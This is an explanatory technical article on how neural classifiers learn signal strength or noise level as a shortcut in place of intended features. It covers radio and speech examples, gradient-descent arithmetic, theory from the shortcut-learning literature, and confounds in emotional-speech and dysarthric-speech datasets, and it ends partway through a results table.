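# Signal strength as a shortcut for neural classifiers, and how dataset design can prevent it

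## What is a shortcut based on signal strength?

A shortcut based on signal strength is a rule by which a classifier sorts recordings by how loud, powerful or clean they are instead of by the property its designers intended, such as the emotion in a voice or the type of transmitter behind a radio signal. A classifier can learn this rule when the recordings of one class in its training data happen to be stronger than those of another. Strength then predicts the class, and training rewards correct predictions whether or not they rely on the intended property. The classifier scores well on test recordings that have the same link between strength and class, but fails on recordings where the link is missing or reversed.

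A classifier is a program that assigns each input, or example, to one of a fixed set of classes. A neural classifier does this with a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic operations with many adjustable numbers. Developers train the network on examples that each have a label, the correct class as recorded by a person or by the procedure that produced the example. Training gradually adjusts the numbers until the network's outputs mostly match the labels. Nobody writes down the decision rule, which makes the method appealing but also means that a wrong rule can go unnoticed.

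### Power, noise and decibels

A digital recording of a sound or a radio wave is a list of numbers, x₁ to x_N, each of them a measurement of the wave at one instant. Its average power is the mean of their squares:

P = (x₁² + x₂² + … + x_N²) / N

The square root of P is the root-mean-square level (RMS level, or just level). "Signal strength" refers to both P and the level, since each determines the other. Images have no exact equivalent, but brightness and contrast are the closest.

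Engineers compare powers in decibels (dB). The difference between two powers P₁ and P₂ is 10 × log₁₀(P₁/P₂) decibels, so doubling the power adds 3 dB and multiplying it by ten adds 10 dB. Doubling the level quadruples the power, which adds 6 dB.

Noise is whatever a recording contains besides the wanted signal, such as hiss from the receiver's electronics or traffic behind a voice. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise, usually expressed in decibels (dB). At 0 dB the two are equally strong, and at 3 dB the signal has about twice the power of the noise. Either signal strength or SNR can become a shortcut, and the two don't always change together. Turning up the amplification multiplies signal and noise alike, so the strength rises but the SNR stays the same. Moving the source further away weakens the signal but not the receiver's own hiss,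 so both strength and SNR fall.

### Two radios at two distances

Suppose an engineer wants a classifier that distinguishes two types of radio, A and B, by the structure of their waveforms. Both types transmit at the same power. The engineer records type A on Monday, 10 metres from the antenna, and type B on Tuesday, 40 metres away. In open space, received power falls with the square of the distance, so the power received from B is one sixteenth of that from A, or 12 dB lower. If the received power is 16 units from A and 1 unit from B, and the receiver's noise power is 0.1 units, the SNR is about 22 dB for A and 10 dB for B.

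The classifier is supposed to use waveform structure, which is called the intended feature. A much simpler rule, answering "A" if the total power exceeds 4 units and "B" otherwise, fits the training examples just as well. The engineer set aside a random fifth of the recordings as a test set, and the simple rule also gets all of those right because they come from the same two days.

The rule can fail when someone uses the classifier in a place where the distances are different. If a B is at 10 metres and an A is at 40, every answer is wrong. If both are at 20 metres, each signal arrives at 4 units plus noise, so the rule gives "A" for both and is right half the time if the two types are equally common.

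Distance and the signal strength it produces are nuisance variables here, which are properties that vary between examples but should not affect the answer. The engineer's recordings are a sample from the training distribution, the population of possible recordings with its particular mix of radio types, distances and noises. The test distribution is the population that supplies the test examples. The engineer split the recordings at random, which made the two distributions identical, so the test could not show whether the classifier had learned the simple rule or the intended one.

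*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) bases its definition of a shortcut on this difference between distributions. Some rules that fit the training examples fail on new examples from the same distribution, which is overfitting. A shortcut works on those new examples but fails on examples from a different distribution, where the intended rule still works. The paper demonstrates this with drawings of stars and moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network learned the positions, so it did very well on new drawings with the same layout but fell to random guessing when position no longer indicated shape. Counting white pixels would also have solved the training task, since the moons were smaller than the stars. That rule resembles the radio threshold because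 it adds up the light in the image and ignores how it is arranged. Geirhos and colleagues point out that nothing in such training data indicates which of these rules the network's designers intended.

In the radio example, distance from the antenna affects signal strength. Distance also differs by class because of how the engineer organised the week. Strength therefore predicts the class, although it doesn't determine whether a radio is an A or a B. If the engineer carried a type B radio closer to the antenna, its received power would rise, but it would still be a type B. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give the usual statistical account, on which a correlation is spurious if it arises by chance or because a third variable drives both of the others. Here the third variable is the recording schedule.

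### How the link enters a dataset

Strength can become tied to class in several ways:

- Someone records the classes with different equipment or in different recording sessions, a session being one continuous capture with one device, place and setting.
- Someone mixes noise into one class by computer, or rescales it, and leaves the other class as it was.
- The files of one class go through different processing, such as heavier compression.
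- Curators keep only the clean, strong examples of a common class and accept whatever they can find of a rare one.
- The dataset has so few sessions that chance produces the link: with two sessions per class, one class gets both of the stronger sessions a third of the time.

Cutting more examples out of the same sessions does not help. Ten thousand clips from Monday all share Monday's distance.

The best-known story of this kind is about photographs of tanks. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), a guide for academic researchers, retells it as a legend, which it probably is. In the story, the US military wanted a model that could recognise tanks, but the photographs with tanks and those without were taken on days with different weather, and the model ended up responding to features such as the number of blue pixels in the sky. The problem is the same as with the two radios, with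 weather in place of distance.

### When strength is a legitimate feature

Signal strength can be a good feature, provided that its link to the class will hold where the classifier is used. Suppose that type A transmits at ten times the power of type B, and that the classifier will be used only at a gate where every vehicle passes the antenna at the same distance. The 10 dB difference in strength is then excellent evidence of the type.

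Whether a correlation is a shortcut does not depend only on causation. Bell and Wang give the example of the moon, whose phase affects both the tides and the brightness of the night. Brightness therefore predicts the tidal range fairly well, although neither affects the other. The correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but it is stable and can be used. Judging whether a correlation is stable requires knowing where the classifier will be used. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and found that the most common criterion, used in 126 of them, was whether a correlation generalises to new data. Researchers rarely specified which new data. Without some limit on the data, every correlation would fail this criterion, because one can always describe a distribution in which it breaks down.

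Emotional speech is a harder case than the gate because signal strength is partly a legitimate cue to emotion. *Crowd Sourced Emotional Multimodal Actors Dataset (CREMA-D)*, by Cao, Cooper and colleagues, describes 7,442 clips of 91 actors speaking 12 sentences in six emotions. Peng and Nuchged (2026) used 4,900 of these clips in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* to study systems that take in speech and answer in text. As a precaution, they measured how well a clip's RMS level alone separates each pair of emotions, both in these clips and in VESUS, a corpus of 10,073 clips from ten speakers.

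They measure separation by the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of one class that a threshold catches against the share of the other class that it catches by mistake, for every possible threshold. The AUC is the probability that a random clip from the generally louder class is louder than a random clip from the other class. An AUC of 0.5 means the separation is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

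| Louder emotion, quieter emotion | CREMA-D: gap in mean level | CREMA-D: AUC | VESUS: gap in mean level | VESUS: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry, sad | 13.7 dB | 0.98 | 5.5 dB | 0.74 |
| Angry, neutral | 10.5 dB | 0.95 | 3.8 dB | 0.72 |
| Happy, sad | 8.0 dB | 0.92 | 4.3 dB | 0.70 |
| Happy, neutral | 4.8 dB | 0.80 | 2.6 dB | 0.68 |
| Neutral, sad | 3.2 dB | 0.79 | 1.7 dB | 0.57 |
| Angry, happy | 5.7 dB | 0.77 | 1.2 dB | 0.58 |

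In CREMA-D, a randomly chosen angry clip is louder than a randomly chosen sad one 98% of the time. The angry clips are 13.7 dB louder on average, more than a twentyfold difference in power. A classifier could tell the two emotions apart almost perfectly by loudness, with no information about pitch, tempo or voice quality.

A model does not necessarily depend on the cue just because it is available. Peng and Nuchged also set every clip to the same level and again trained a simple decoder to predict the emotion from the models' internal states. The decoder's accuracy changed by at most 0.022. This may be partly because the models' input stages already adjust the level.

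Signal strength can be a legitimate cue to emotion, since angry people do speak louder. *The effects of vocal emotions and emotional context on the neural tracking of speech envelopes* (2026) summarises earlier research in which raised amplitude is typical of anger and reduced intensity is common in sadness, and attributes these patterns partly to the physical effects of arousal. Loka, Lili and colleagues (2026), in *AlbEmo*, provide a fairly controlled measurement. Ten Albanian speakers recorded the same six sentences in seven emotional styles, about 15 to 20 centimetres from the same type of microphone, with automatic gain control switched off. Relative to each speaker's neutral voice, anger was 8.8 dB louder and sadness 3.3 dB quieter. Moving from 15 to 20 centimetres away would change the level by only about 2.5 dB, so distance cannot explain the anger figure, though it could explain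 much of the sadness figure. However, the on-screen instructions asked for a loud voice in anger and a low, heavy one in sadness, so some of the difference comes from what the speakers were told to do.

Microphone distance can also change the level by as much as emotion does. In open air, moving a microphone from 20 centimetres to just under a metre away lowers the level by 13.7 dB, which equals the gap between angry and sad speech in CREMA-D. Indoors, reflections from the walls make the loss smaller. The recording procedure matters as well. For *The Ryerson Audio-Visual Database of Emotional Speech and Song (RAVDESS)*, another acted corpus, the recording team set microphone levels while each actor produced very angry expressions. Readjusting the level before every emotion would erase most of the difference between emotions. The table is consistent with this, since the gap between angry and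 sad speech is 13.7 dB in one corpus and 5.5 dB in the other, so its size depends on the corpus as well as on the emotions.

In *BERSting at the Screams*, Tuttösí, Dhillon and colleagues (2025) varied distance and vocal effort together. They had 98 actors speak, shout and scream nonsense phrases in seven emotions at home, with a smartphone placed anywhere from beside the face to the far side of a wall. Intensity fell with distance and rose with shouting, and they conclude that intensity alone cannot identify either the distance or the speaker's arousal. When they ran an existing four-emotion classifier on the recordings without further training, it labelled most clips as angry and recognised neutral speech much better when the actor was not shouting. They suggest shouting as a possible cause. Level may be only part of the cause, because shouting also raises pitch and no listeners had yet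 checked that the clips conveyed the intended emotions.

Whether level is a shortcut for speech emotion depends on where the classifier is used. With a headset that keeps the microphone at a fixed distance and gain, level carries real information about anger. With a phone lying somewhere in a room, a threshold on level will mistake distant angry speech for calm speech. Loudness seems to play a limited role for human listeners. *The Contribution of Sound Intensity in Vocal Emotion Perception* found that intensity alone does not change which emotion people hear in a voice, although it adds to the emotion's significance.

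Using strength is easier to justify in signal detection, the task of deciding whether a signal is present in noise. If signal and noise are independent, their powers add, so on average a recording that contains the signal has more energy than one with the same noise and no signal. This holds wherever the detector is used, but high energy doesn't guarantee that a signal is present. For example, if the noise has a power of 1 unit and the signal 0.5, a detector might report a signal whenever the total exceeds 1.25. A passing lorry or a second transmitter that adds 0.5 units of noise would raise the total to 1.5, the same reading the signal would produce.

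*Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, considers reliance on a correlated feature harmful when the feature alone is enough to trigger the prediction of a class that is absent. Otherwise such reliance can be harmless, since people use context too. An energy threshold meets the criterion for harm once the noise is no longer steady. A detector that also checks the signal's structure can use the extra energy as evidence and still reject the lorry.

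## Why do networks use signal strength when the intended feature is present?

Networks tend to learn a rule based on signal strength first because even a very short recording is enough to measure power precisely, and learning the rule often takes only small changes to the network's parameters. Whether the network keeps using the rule through the rest of training depends on the examples the rule gets wrong, and theories disagree on this point.

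### What power reveals in 128 samples

In one example, two classes of radio recording differ only in signal power, so there is no intended feature to find. Each recording has 128 complex samples, which are pairs of numbers, and the power of a sample is the sum of their squares. The recordings contain white noise, which has equal power at all frequencies, and a signal that fills half the frequency band. Both follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). The noise has an average power of 1. The SNR is 0 dB in the weaker class and 3 dB in the stronger, so the signal has an average power of 1 or about 2.

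The powers of signal and noise add, which gives a mean total power of 2 in the weaker class and 3 in the stronger. Single recordings stray from these means. To see how far, split each recording with a Fourier transform into 128 frequency bins, which together have the same total power as the samples. Sixty-four bins hold only noise and have a mean power of 1. The other 64 hold noise plus the whole signal, squeezed to twice its average density, so their mean power is 1 + 2 = 3 in the weaker class and 1 + 4 = 5 in the stronger. For Gaussian data, the power in a bin has a variance equal to the square of its mean. The bins are nearly independent, so the variance of a recording's average power is the sum of the bins' variances divided by 128²:

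Weaker class: (64 × 3² + 64 × 1²) / 128² = 0.039, a standard deviation of 0.20

Stronger class: (64 × 5² + 64 × 1²) / 128² = 0.102, a standard deviation of 0.32

A threshold at 2.38 lies 1.94 standard deviations from each mean. With bell-curve distributions, power alone therefore gives the correct class about 97% of the time. The standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the recording's length, so the same kind of threshold is correct about 83% of the time with 32 samples and more than 99.9% of the time with 512.

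This precision depends on fixed amplification and a fixed noise level. Total powers of 2 and 3 are only 1.8 dB apart, so if the amplification varied between recordings with a standard deviation of 2 dB, the threshold would be right only about two thirds of the time. Power therefore separates the classes best when every recording came from one simulator or one receiver with fixed settings. Rescaling every recording to the same total power would make the threshold useless, but the signal's half of the band would still hold a larger share of the power in the stronger class.

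### Why training finds strength first

Developers usually train networks by gradient descent. They define a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are, and compute how fast the loss would change if each weight, an adjustable number in the network, rose slightly. These rates of change form the gradient. Each training step moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount proportional to that weight's rate.

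A classifier with two weights is enough to show why a network uses signal strength even when the intended feature is present. Its output is f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and it predicts class +1 if f is positive and class −1 otherwise. The intended feature x₁ always equals the correct label y, which is +1 or −1. The strength feature x₂ is the recording's level relative to the midpoint between the classes. It is +5 or −5, and its sign matches the label in 95% of examples. The loss is cross-entropy, the standard choice for classifiers, which for two classes is log(1 + e^(−yf)). The product yf, called the margin, is positive when the answer is right, in which case it grows with the size of the output.

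Both weights start at zero, where every example affects the gradient with the same factor of ½. The size of the gradient is then:

For w₁: ½ × 1 = 0.5

For w₂: ½ × 5 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 2.25

The gradients for the intended feature and signal strength are in the ratio 1 to 4.5, and after a small first step their weights are in the same ratio. The classifier then multiplies each weight by its feature. Strength is five times as large as the intended feature, so their contributions to the output are in the ratio 1 to 22.5. A feature's size counts twice, once in the gradient and once in the output, while its reliability matters much less. Strength would initially contribute more to the output as long as it agreed with the label in more than 52% of examples.

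Fazla and Hashemi (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*. In their model, the intended feature's contribution initially grows at a rate of β_c/2 and the shortcut's at β_s(2α − 1)/2, where α is the share of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label, and β_c and β_s measure how strongly the network responds to the intended feature and the shortcut. The example above has β_c = 1, β_s = 25 and α = 0.95. Their proof assumes that separate parts of the network handle the two features and describes only the beginning of training. They also tracked a 50-layer image network as it learned Waterbirds, a standard benchmark of land and water birds in which the background usually matches the bird. The background's contribution to the output settled much sooner than the bird's.

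A feature can be large simply because it affects every part of the input. Many speech classifiers take in a spectrogram, a grid of cells that gives the level in decibels at each frequency and moment. Raising a recording's level by 3 dB raises every cell by 3 dB. Suppose the intended feature also changes cells by 3 dB, but only one cell in 25. The feature size that matters for the gradient grows with the square root of the number of cells changed, so signal strength is five times as large as the intended feature.

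### What happens to the exceptions

The weight on strength, w₂, cannot keep growing at its initial pace, because raising it increases the loss on the 5% of examples in which strength points to the wrong class. If strength acted alone, its contribution would level off at log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. The 5% would then account for three quarters of the total loss, and their gradient on w₂ would exactly cancel that of the other 95%. Both groups would still increase w₁, the weight on the intended feature, so it would keep growing at about a fifth of its original rate.

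With a step size of 0.1, strength contributes 2.5 to the output after ten steps, while the intended feature contributes 0.2. The intended feature takes well over 200 steps to contribute as much as strength. From then on, the classifier gets the exceptions right and relies more and more on the intended feature as training continues. A developer who stopped training before that point would get a classifier that depends on strength.

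This recovery requires some recordings in which signal strength points to the wrong type. The example of the two radios recorded on Monday and Tuesday has none, because every type A recording was stronger than every type B recording. With 100% agreement between strength and type, the contributions stay at exactly 1 to 25 however long training lasts, since no example separates one feature from the other.

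Networks with more than one layer behave in a partly similar way. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analysed a network with two layers of weights and ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The correct label depended on whether two input values had the same sign, so neither value was informative alone, while the shortcut was a single input value. The network was trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. The learned shortcut feature grew exponentially from early in training. Once it dominated, most examples already had large margins and produced almost no gradient, which suppressed learning of the intended feature.

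They prove that accuracy tends to 100% on ordinary examples and to 0% on exceptions as the number of input dimensions grows and exceptions become vanishingly rare. This happens even when the data would be enough to learn the intended rule if the shortcut were absent. In simulations where exceptions were more common, the network learned the intended feature around step 500 but also kept the shortcut, in a separate set of units. In a simplified calculation for a single unit, the shortcut's margin settles at the same value as in the two-weight example, log((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the share of exceptions.

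The training method also affects how much a network relies on a shortcut. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compared SGD with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, on an artificial task with a complex intended feature and a simple shortcut. Networks trained with SGD relied heavily on the shortcut, while those trained with Adam made more use of the intended feature and were more accurate on test data. In the two-weight example, Adam's first step would be the same size for both weights, which would reduce strength's initial advantage from 22.5 to 5.

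### Strength in a raw waveform

A network needs more computation to measure strength when its input is a raw waveform. Sound and radio waves swing equally above and below zero, so they average zero at any strength, and no weighted sum of the samples can separate loud recordings from quiet ones. The network has to compute something like a square or an absolute value.

Power is a relatively simple statistic. The mean of a distribution is a first-order statistic. Variances and covariances, which describe how values spread and vary together, are second-order, and so is power, because the power of a zero-mean wave is its variance. More intricate patterns are third-order or higher. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, found that image networks first classify by means and covariances and use higher-order statistics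 only later. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) supports this with tests on artificial data that matched only the low-order statistics of the training set. Networks classified this data well early in training but lost the ability later. In *Sliding down the stairs* (2024), a network with two layers of weights learned the mean, then the covariance, then the higher-order structure. Between these stages, its test error stopped improving for long periods.

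Networks should therefore learn power before an intended feature that shows up only in higher-order statistics, but not necessarily before the shape of the spectrum, which is also second-order. The reason for this order is less certain than the order itself. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for a science of training dynamics, raises the possibility that networks favour patterns that occur very often in the data, and that these patterns happen to be simple. Networks would favour power under either explanation, because it is a simple statistic and affects every sample of a recording.

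### Predictivity and availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues distinguish two properties that people often conflate when they call a feature "strong". Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label, measured as the share of examples in which it points to the right class. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. In the two-weight example, the intended feature is 100% predictive and signal strength is 95% predictive, but signal strength is more available because it is larger.

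Using a second feature can be sensible when neither feature is perfect. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data, and defined shortcut bias as how much more the network relied on the shortcut than the optimal classifier did. They generated examples from two hidden features and spread those features over 100 input values. The intended feature had a predictivity of 90%, and the shortcut's was the same or lower. They raised the shortcut's availability by multiplying its values, by up to 64 times in some experiments.

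When the two features were equally predictive, the networks preferred the more available one. With enough amplification, they preferred the shortcut even when it was less predictive. With 64-fold amplification and a shortcut predictivity of 85%, networks with more layers were more biased toward the shortcut. Linear networks showed relatively little bias, and replacing their linear units with ReLU units increased it.

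They also derived a formula for the trade-off in very wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The network relies too heavily on a more available feature whenever that feature's amplification, multiplied by the distance of its class means from zero, exceeds the same product for the competing feature. For example, if the competing feature has 90% predictivity, a feature with five times the amplification needs a predictivity of only about 60% to exceed it. The derivation assumes that examples vary little within each class and approximates the network's response with a simpler function, so the 60% is only a guide.

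Their image experiments gave a similar result. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class. The network relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when that colour was the less reliable cue. In Waterbirds, they made the background less available by enlarging the bird or by removing patches or colour from the background. Each change improved accuracy on birds whose background pointed to the wrong class.

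### Why a perfect intended feature may not be enough

In the two-weight example, the classifier could fix the exceptions only by using the intended feature. With real recordings, it could also use the noise unique to each recording. Puli, Zhang and colleagues, in *Don’t blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, examined this with a task in which each example had 300 values: a shortcut of size 10 that agreed with the label in 90% of training examples, an intended feature of size 1 that always agreed, and 298 values of random noise.

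A linear classifier trained on 1,000 examples got all of them right, but its accuracy was below 40% on test data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. It scored about 90% on test examples where the shortcut pointed to the right class and about 30% on the others. Even after 50,000 passes through the training data, its overall test accuracy was still below 50%. The classifier had used the shortcut for most training examples and memorised the noise in the exceptions.

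One explanation is based on how cross-entropy loss affects a linear classifier's weights. Once the classifier gets every training example right, it can still lower the loss by increasing the margins, so its weights keep growing. Earlier mathematical work showed that their direction approaches that of the max-margin solution, the set of weights with the smallest overall size (the square root of the sum of their squares) that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. This solution favors large features because they need smaller weights to produce the same margin. For a margin of 1, the intended feature needs a weight of 1, while the shortcut needs only 0.1.

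The classifier then needs to correct the exceptions, and it can use their noise to do so. Suppose each exception's noise values are multiplied by its label, and the results are added up across all exceptions. Weights proportional to this sum raise the margin of every exception, because its own noise is part of the sum. The increase grows in proportion to the number of noise values. Other training examples match the sum only by chance, so the effect on them grows with the square root of that number. With enough noise values, the classifier can correct the exceptions and barely disturb the rest. The correction doesn't help with new exceptions, because their noise is different.

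Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the intended feature if exceptions make up less than a tenth of the data, there are many noise values relative to exceptions, and the shortcut is large enough. People often blame memorisation of exceptions on networks with too many weights, but the result can hold even when the classifier has fewer weights than training examples. A radio recording of 128 complex samples contains 256 numbers, mostly affected by noise that never repeats, which a classifier could use to memorise exceptions.

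Margin control, the proposed remedy, changes the loss so that very large margins increase it. One version adds a penalty proportional to f², the square of the output. Examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label have larger margins than the exceptions, so pushing all margins towards the same value makes the shortcut less useful. In the linear task, with more examples than input values, only a classifier that ignores both the shortcut and the noise can give every example the same margin.

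Puli and colleagues tested four versions on Waterbirds and two other datasets. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise blond hair, with gender as the shortcut. In CivilComments, the task was to recognise toxic online comments, with mentions of demographic groups as the shortcut. The table gives the worst-group accuracy, which is the network's lowest accuracy on any combination of class and shortcut. Just Train Twice, an existing method, trains one network and then a second, giving extra weight to the examples the first got wrong. The developer tunes each method on a validation set, which is data set aside for tuning that may or may not have shortcut labels.

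| Dataset | Shortcut labelled for tuning? | Standard training | Just Train Twice | Margin control (range of four versions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Yes | 70.8% | 71.7% | 75.9–80.5% |
| Waterbirds | No | 69.1% | 71.7% | 74.5–78.7% |
| CelebA | Yes | 72.8% | 75.2% | 79.4–82.8% |
| CelebA | No | 57.5% | 53.3% | 70.3–76.7% |
| CivilComments | Yes | 60.1% | 69.9% | 67.8–69.9% |
| CivilComments | No | 60.7% | 53.4% | 65.6–67.8% |

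Margin control beat standard training in every row, and its advantage over Just Train Twice was clearest on CelebA and CivilComments without shortcut labels. But each figure averages only two training runs, and the standard-training result in the first CelebA row had a standard deviation of 9.4 points. Adjusting the step size and the penalty on large weights also changed the accuracy of standard training on CelebA by more than 20 points. Even the best models misclassified about a fifth to a third of the worst group.

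### The kernel analysis

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) argue in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that large margins are only part of the explanation. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how much a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. Its value for two examples is the dot product of two gradients, one per example, of the output with respect to all the weights. In extremely wide networks the kernel barely changes during training, which makes it possible to calculate the whole course of training.

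The calculation breaks the network's output into patterns called eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue. When the loss is the squared difference between output and label, the error in each pattern shrinks independently, in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where η is the step size, λ the eigenvalue and t the time, so the network learns patterns with large eigenvalues first. In the two-weight example, the eigenvalues are about 25.8 and 0.18. The error in the first pattern, which is almost entirely signal strength, shrinks about 140 times faster than the error in the second.

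Lim and colleagues studied linear networks trained on clustered data, where most examples are in clusters that share the shortcut. They found that the larger clusters produce larger eigenvalues, so the network learns the shortcut sooner. The shortcut also keeps a larger influence after training, provided that the examples vary within each cluster. If they barely vary, the sizes of the clusters stop mattering.

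Adding noise to the two-weight example shows why variation matters. Without noise, the classifier with the lowest squared error uses only the intended feature. With independent noise of variance 0.1 on both features, the best classifier gets an average contribution of 0.66 from the intended feature and 0.31 from strength. With a variance of 1, the intended feature contributes 0.18 and strength 0.71, and the classifier gets most exceptions wrong. This happens because the same noise affects the intended feature, which has size 1, much more than strength, which has size 5. With a variance of 1, the intended feature alone would be right only 84% of the time, compared with 95% for strength. Relying on strength is therefore the best policy for the training distribution, and further training would not remove that reliance.

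Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) report experiments consistent with this explanation in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*. They used Colored-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour usually indicates the class. The network learned colour quickly and digit shape later. Adding Gaussian noise to the images increased its dependence on colour, although the noise carried no information about the class. Smaller training batches, which make each step more random, reduced the dependence. In their theory, they model training examples as players in a game and assume that separate subnetworks for the two features already exist, so the theory does not explain how those subnetworks form.

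Lim and colleagues prove that controlling the margin by adding a penalty on f² to the squared-error loss does not change the relative influence of the features. Under cross-entropy, a very strong penalty leads to the same decision boundary as squared error, which can still depend on the shortcut. In their tests on Waterbirds and CelebA, ResNet-18 learned shortcuts under cross-entropy, squared error, and cross-entropy with the penalty.

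The evidence from these image tests is weaker than the proofs. Lim and colleagues compared the network's answers with "shortcut labels", which they had chosen by examining the network's own test predictions, so some match was guaranteed. The differences were also small. On Waterbirds, the network agreed with the shortcut labels about 83% of the time and with the correct labels about 82%. They also used a more independent measure, how closely each set of labels aligned with the kernel's largest eigenfunctions. The shortcut labels aligned better in all four datasets, but on Waterbirds with cross-entropy the average difference was smaller than its variation between runs.

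Previous training can reverse the preference. When Lim and colleagues trained ResNet-18 from scratch to tell dogs from cats, with fur colour as the shortcut, it relied on colour. A copy first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that includes dogs and cats, relied more on the animals themselves. A feature's availability therefore depends partly on the network's previous training, and a shortcut found in a network trained from scratch may be weaker in a pretrained one.

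### How far the theories apply to signal strength

In all of these accounts, a feature can dominate because it is large, widespread or simple, even when another feature predicts the label better, but the accounts differ on what keeps it dominant. Hermann and colleagues attribute this mainly to nonlinearity, since their linear networks showed little bias. Puli and colleagues and Lim and colleagues find shortcut learning in purely linear classifiers. The results probably differ because Hermann and colleagues built every input from only two features, so a linear classifier had no separate noise it could use to memorise exceptions.

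The disagreement over margin control has a similar source. Puli and colleagues assume that the intended feature is noise-free and always predicts the correct label, so a classifier can achieve equal margins. Lim and colleagues assume that examples vary around their cluster's average, which forces a linear classifier to compromise. Radio recordings at low SNR look more like the second case. Margin control may still help, but there is less reason to expect it to remove a strength shortcut completely.

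None of these experiments varied the power of a recording. Hermann and colleagues came closest by amplifying a feature in synthetic data, but they amplified only one of the two features, whereas turning up a recording amplifies everything in it, including the intended feature. Lim and colleagues analyze only clusters whose averages are of similar size, and a difference in signal strength can violate that condition.

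The proofs by LaBonte and Muthukumar and by Hermann and colleagues also leave a mathematical gap, because their ReLU networks have no offsets, the constants that ordinary networks add to each unit's input. Without offsets, doubling every input value doubles the output and cannot change its sign, so the network cannot apply a threshold to the power of a raw waveform. It could use strength only if the input already contained a value that was positive for strong recordings and negative for weak ones, as in the two-weight example. Ordinary networks can learn the threshold because they have offsets, but these proofs do not establish how quickly.

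## What has been found in speech recordings?

In two widely used databases of disordered speech, the recordings of patients are noisier than those of healthy speakers, and classifiers can identify the patients by the noise between their words. This is the clearest documented case in speech of classes that differ in recording quality. Detectors of fake speech have a related problem, in which the nuisance variable is the length of the silence around the words.

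### Dysarthria and background noise

Dysarthria is a disorder of the motor control of speech, caused by brain injury or by conditions such as cerebral palsy and Parkinson's disease. Speech pathologists assess it by ear, which takes time and depends on the listener, so researchers have tried to automate the task. Many have tested their classifiers on UA-Speech and TORGO, two databases with recordings of dysarthric speakers and healthy controls. Both were designed for speech recognition, where varied recording conditions can be useful because a recogniser has to cope with them. A dysarthria classifier, however, needs recording conditions that don't differ between patients and controls.

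Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi (2022), in *On Using the UA-Speech and TORGO Databases to Validate Automatic Dysarthric Speech*, checked whether recording conditions differ between patients and controls. They used a neural network to estimate the signal-to-noise ratio of every utterance. The estimates averaged 3.7 dB for controls and −7.6 dB for patients in UA-Speech, and 2.1 dB and −4.0 dB in TORGO. At −7.6 dB, the noise has nearly six times the power of the speech.

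These figures are rough because, as Schu and colleagues note, reliable SNR estimation is an open problem. Other estimators gave them very different absolute values, but all showed a considerable gap between the groups. SNR also varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of 11.5 to 16.1 dB. If the estimates followed bell curves, a random control utterance would have a higher SNR than a random patient utterance about 72% of the time in UA-Speech and 62% of the time in TORGO. This makes SNR a much weaker cue in these datasets than loudness is for angry and sad speech in CREMA-D.

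A low SNR also doesn't prove that the room was noisier, since a patient with a weak voice would have a lower SNR in the same room. The second experiment avoids this problem by removing the speech. Schu and colleagues used a speech recogniser to align each utterance with its text, then cut it into segments with speech and segments without. About 70% of the audio in UA-Speech and 62% in TORGO was non-speech. They then trained seven types of classifier on the speech segments alone, on the non-speech segments alone and on complete utterances.

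Three of the seven were support vector machines, a standard type of classifier that works on lists of measurements. One used several thousand general acoustic measurements from the openSMILE toolkit. Another used mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which summarise the shape of the spectrum, and the third used "sparsity" features, which describe how the magnitudes at each frequency are distributed. Two were neural networks that took spectrograms as input. One of these, called speech representation learning, also learned to compress the spectrogram and reconstruct it. The last two used wav2vec2, a network already trained on a large amount of speech. In one version, Schu and colleagues trained only a small classifier on its outputs, and in the other they also adjusted ("fine-tuned") part of wav2vec2.

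They trained each classifier on all speakers but one, then classified the remaining speaker by majority vote over that person's recordings. They repeated this for every speaker, with three random starting points. Holding out a speaker prevents a classifier from succeeding by recognising a familiar voice, but it can't show whether the classifier relies on the recording conditions. The random split in the example of the two radios has the same limitation.

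The table gives the percentage of speakers that each classifier assigned to the right group.

| Classifier | UA-Speech: speech | UA-Speech: non-speech | TORGO: speech | TORGO: non-speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| openSMILE features | 81.0 | 84.5 | 60.0 | 82.2 |
| MFCCs | 81.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 | 88.9 |
| Sparsity features | 94.0 | 96.4 | 73.3 | 93.3 |
| Spectrogram network | 95.2 | 97.6 | 53.3 | 77.8 |
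| Speech representation learning | 98.8 | 100.0 | 71.1 | 100.0 |
| wav2vec2, fine-tuned | 95.2 | 97.6 | 60.0 | 57.8 |
| wav2vec2, not fine-tuned | 54.8 | 58.3 | 55.6 | 57.8 |

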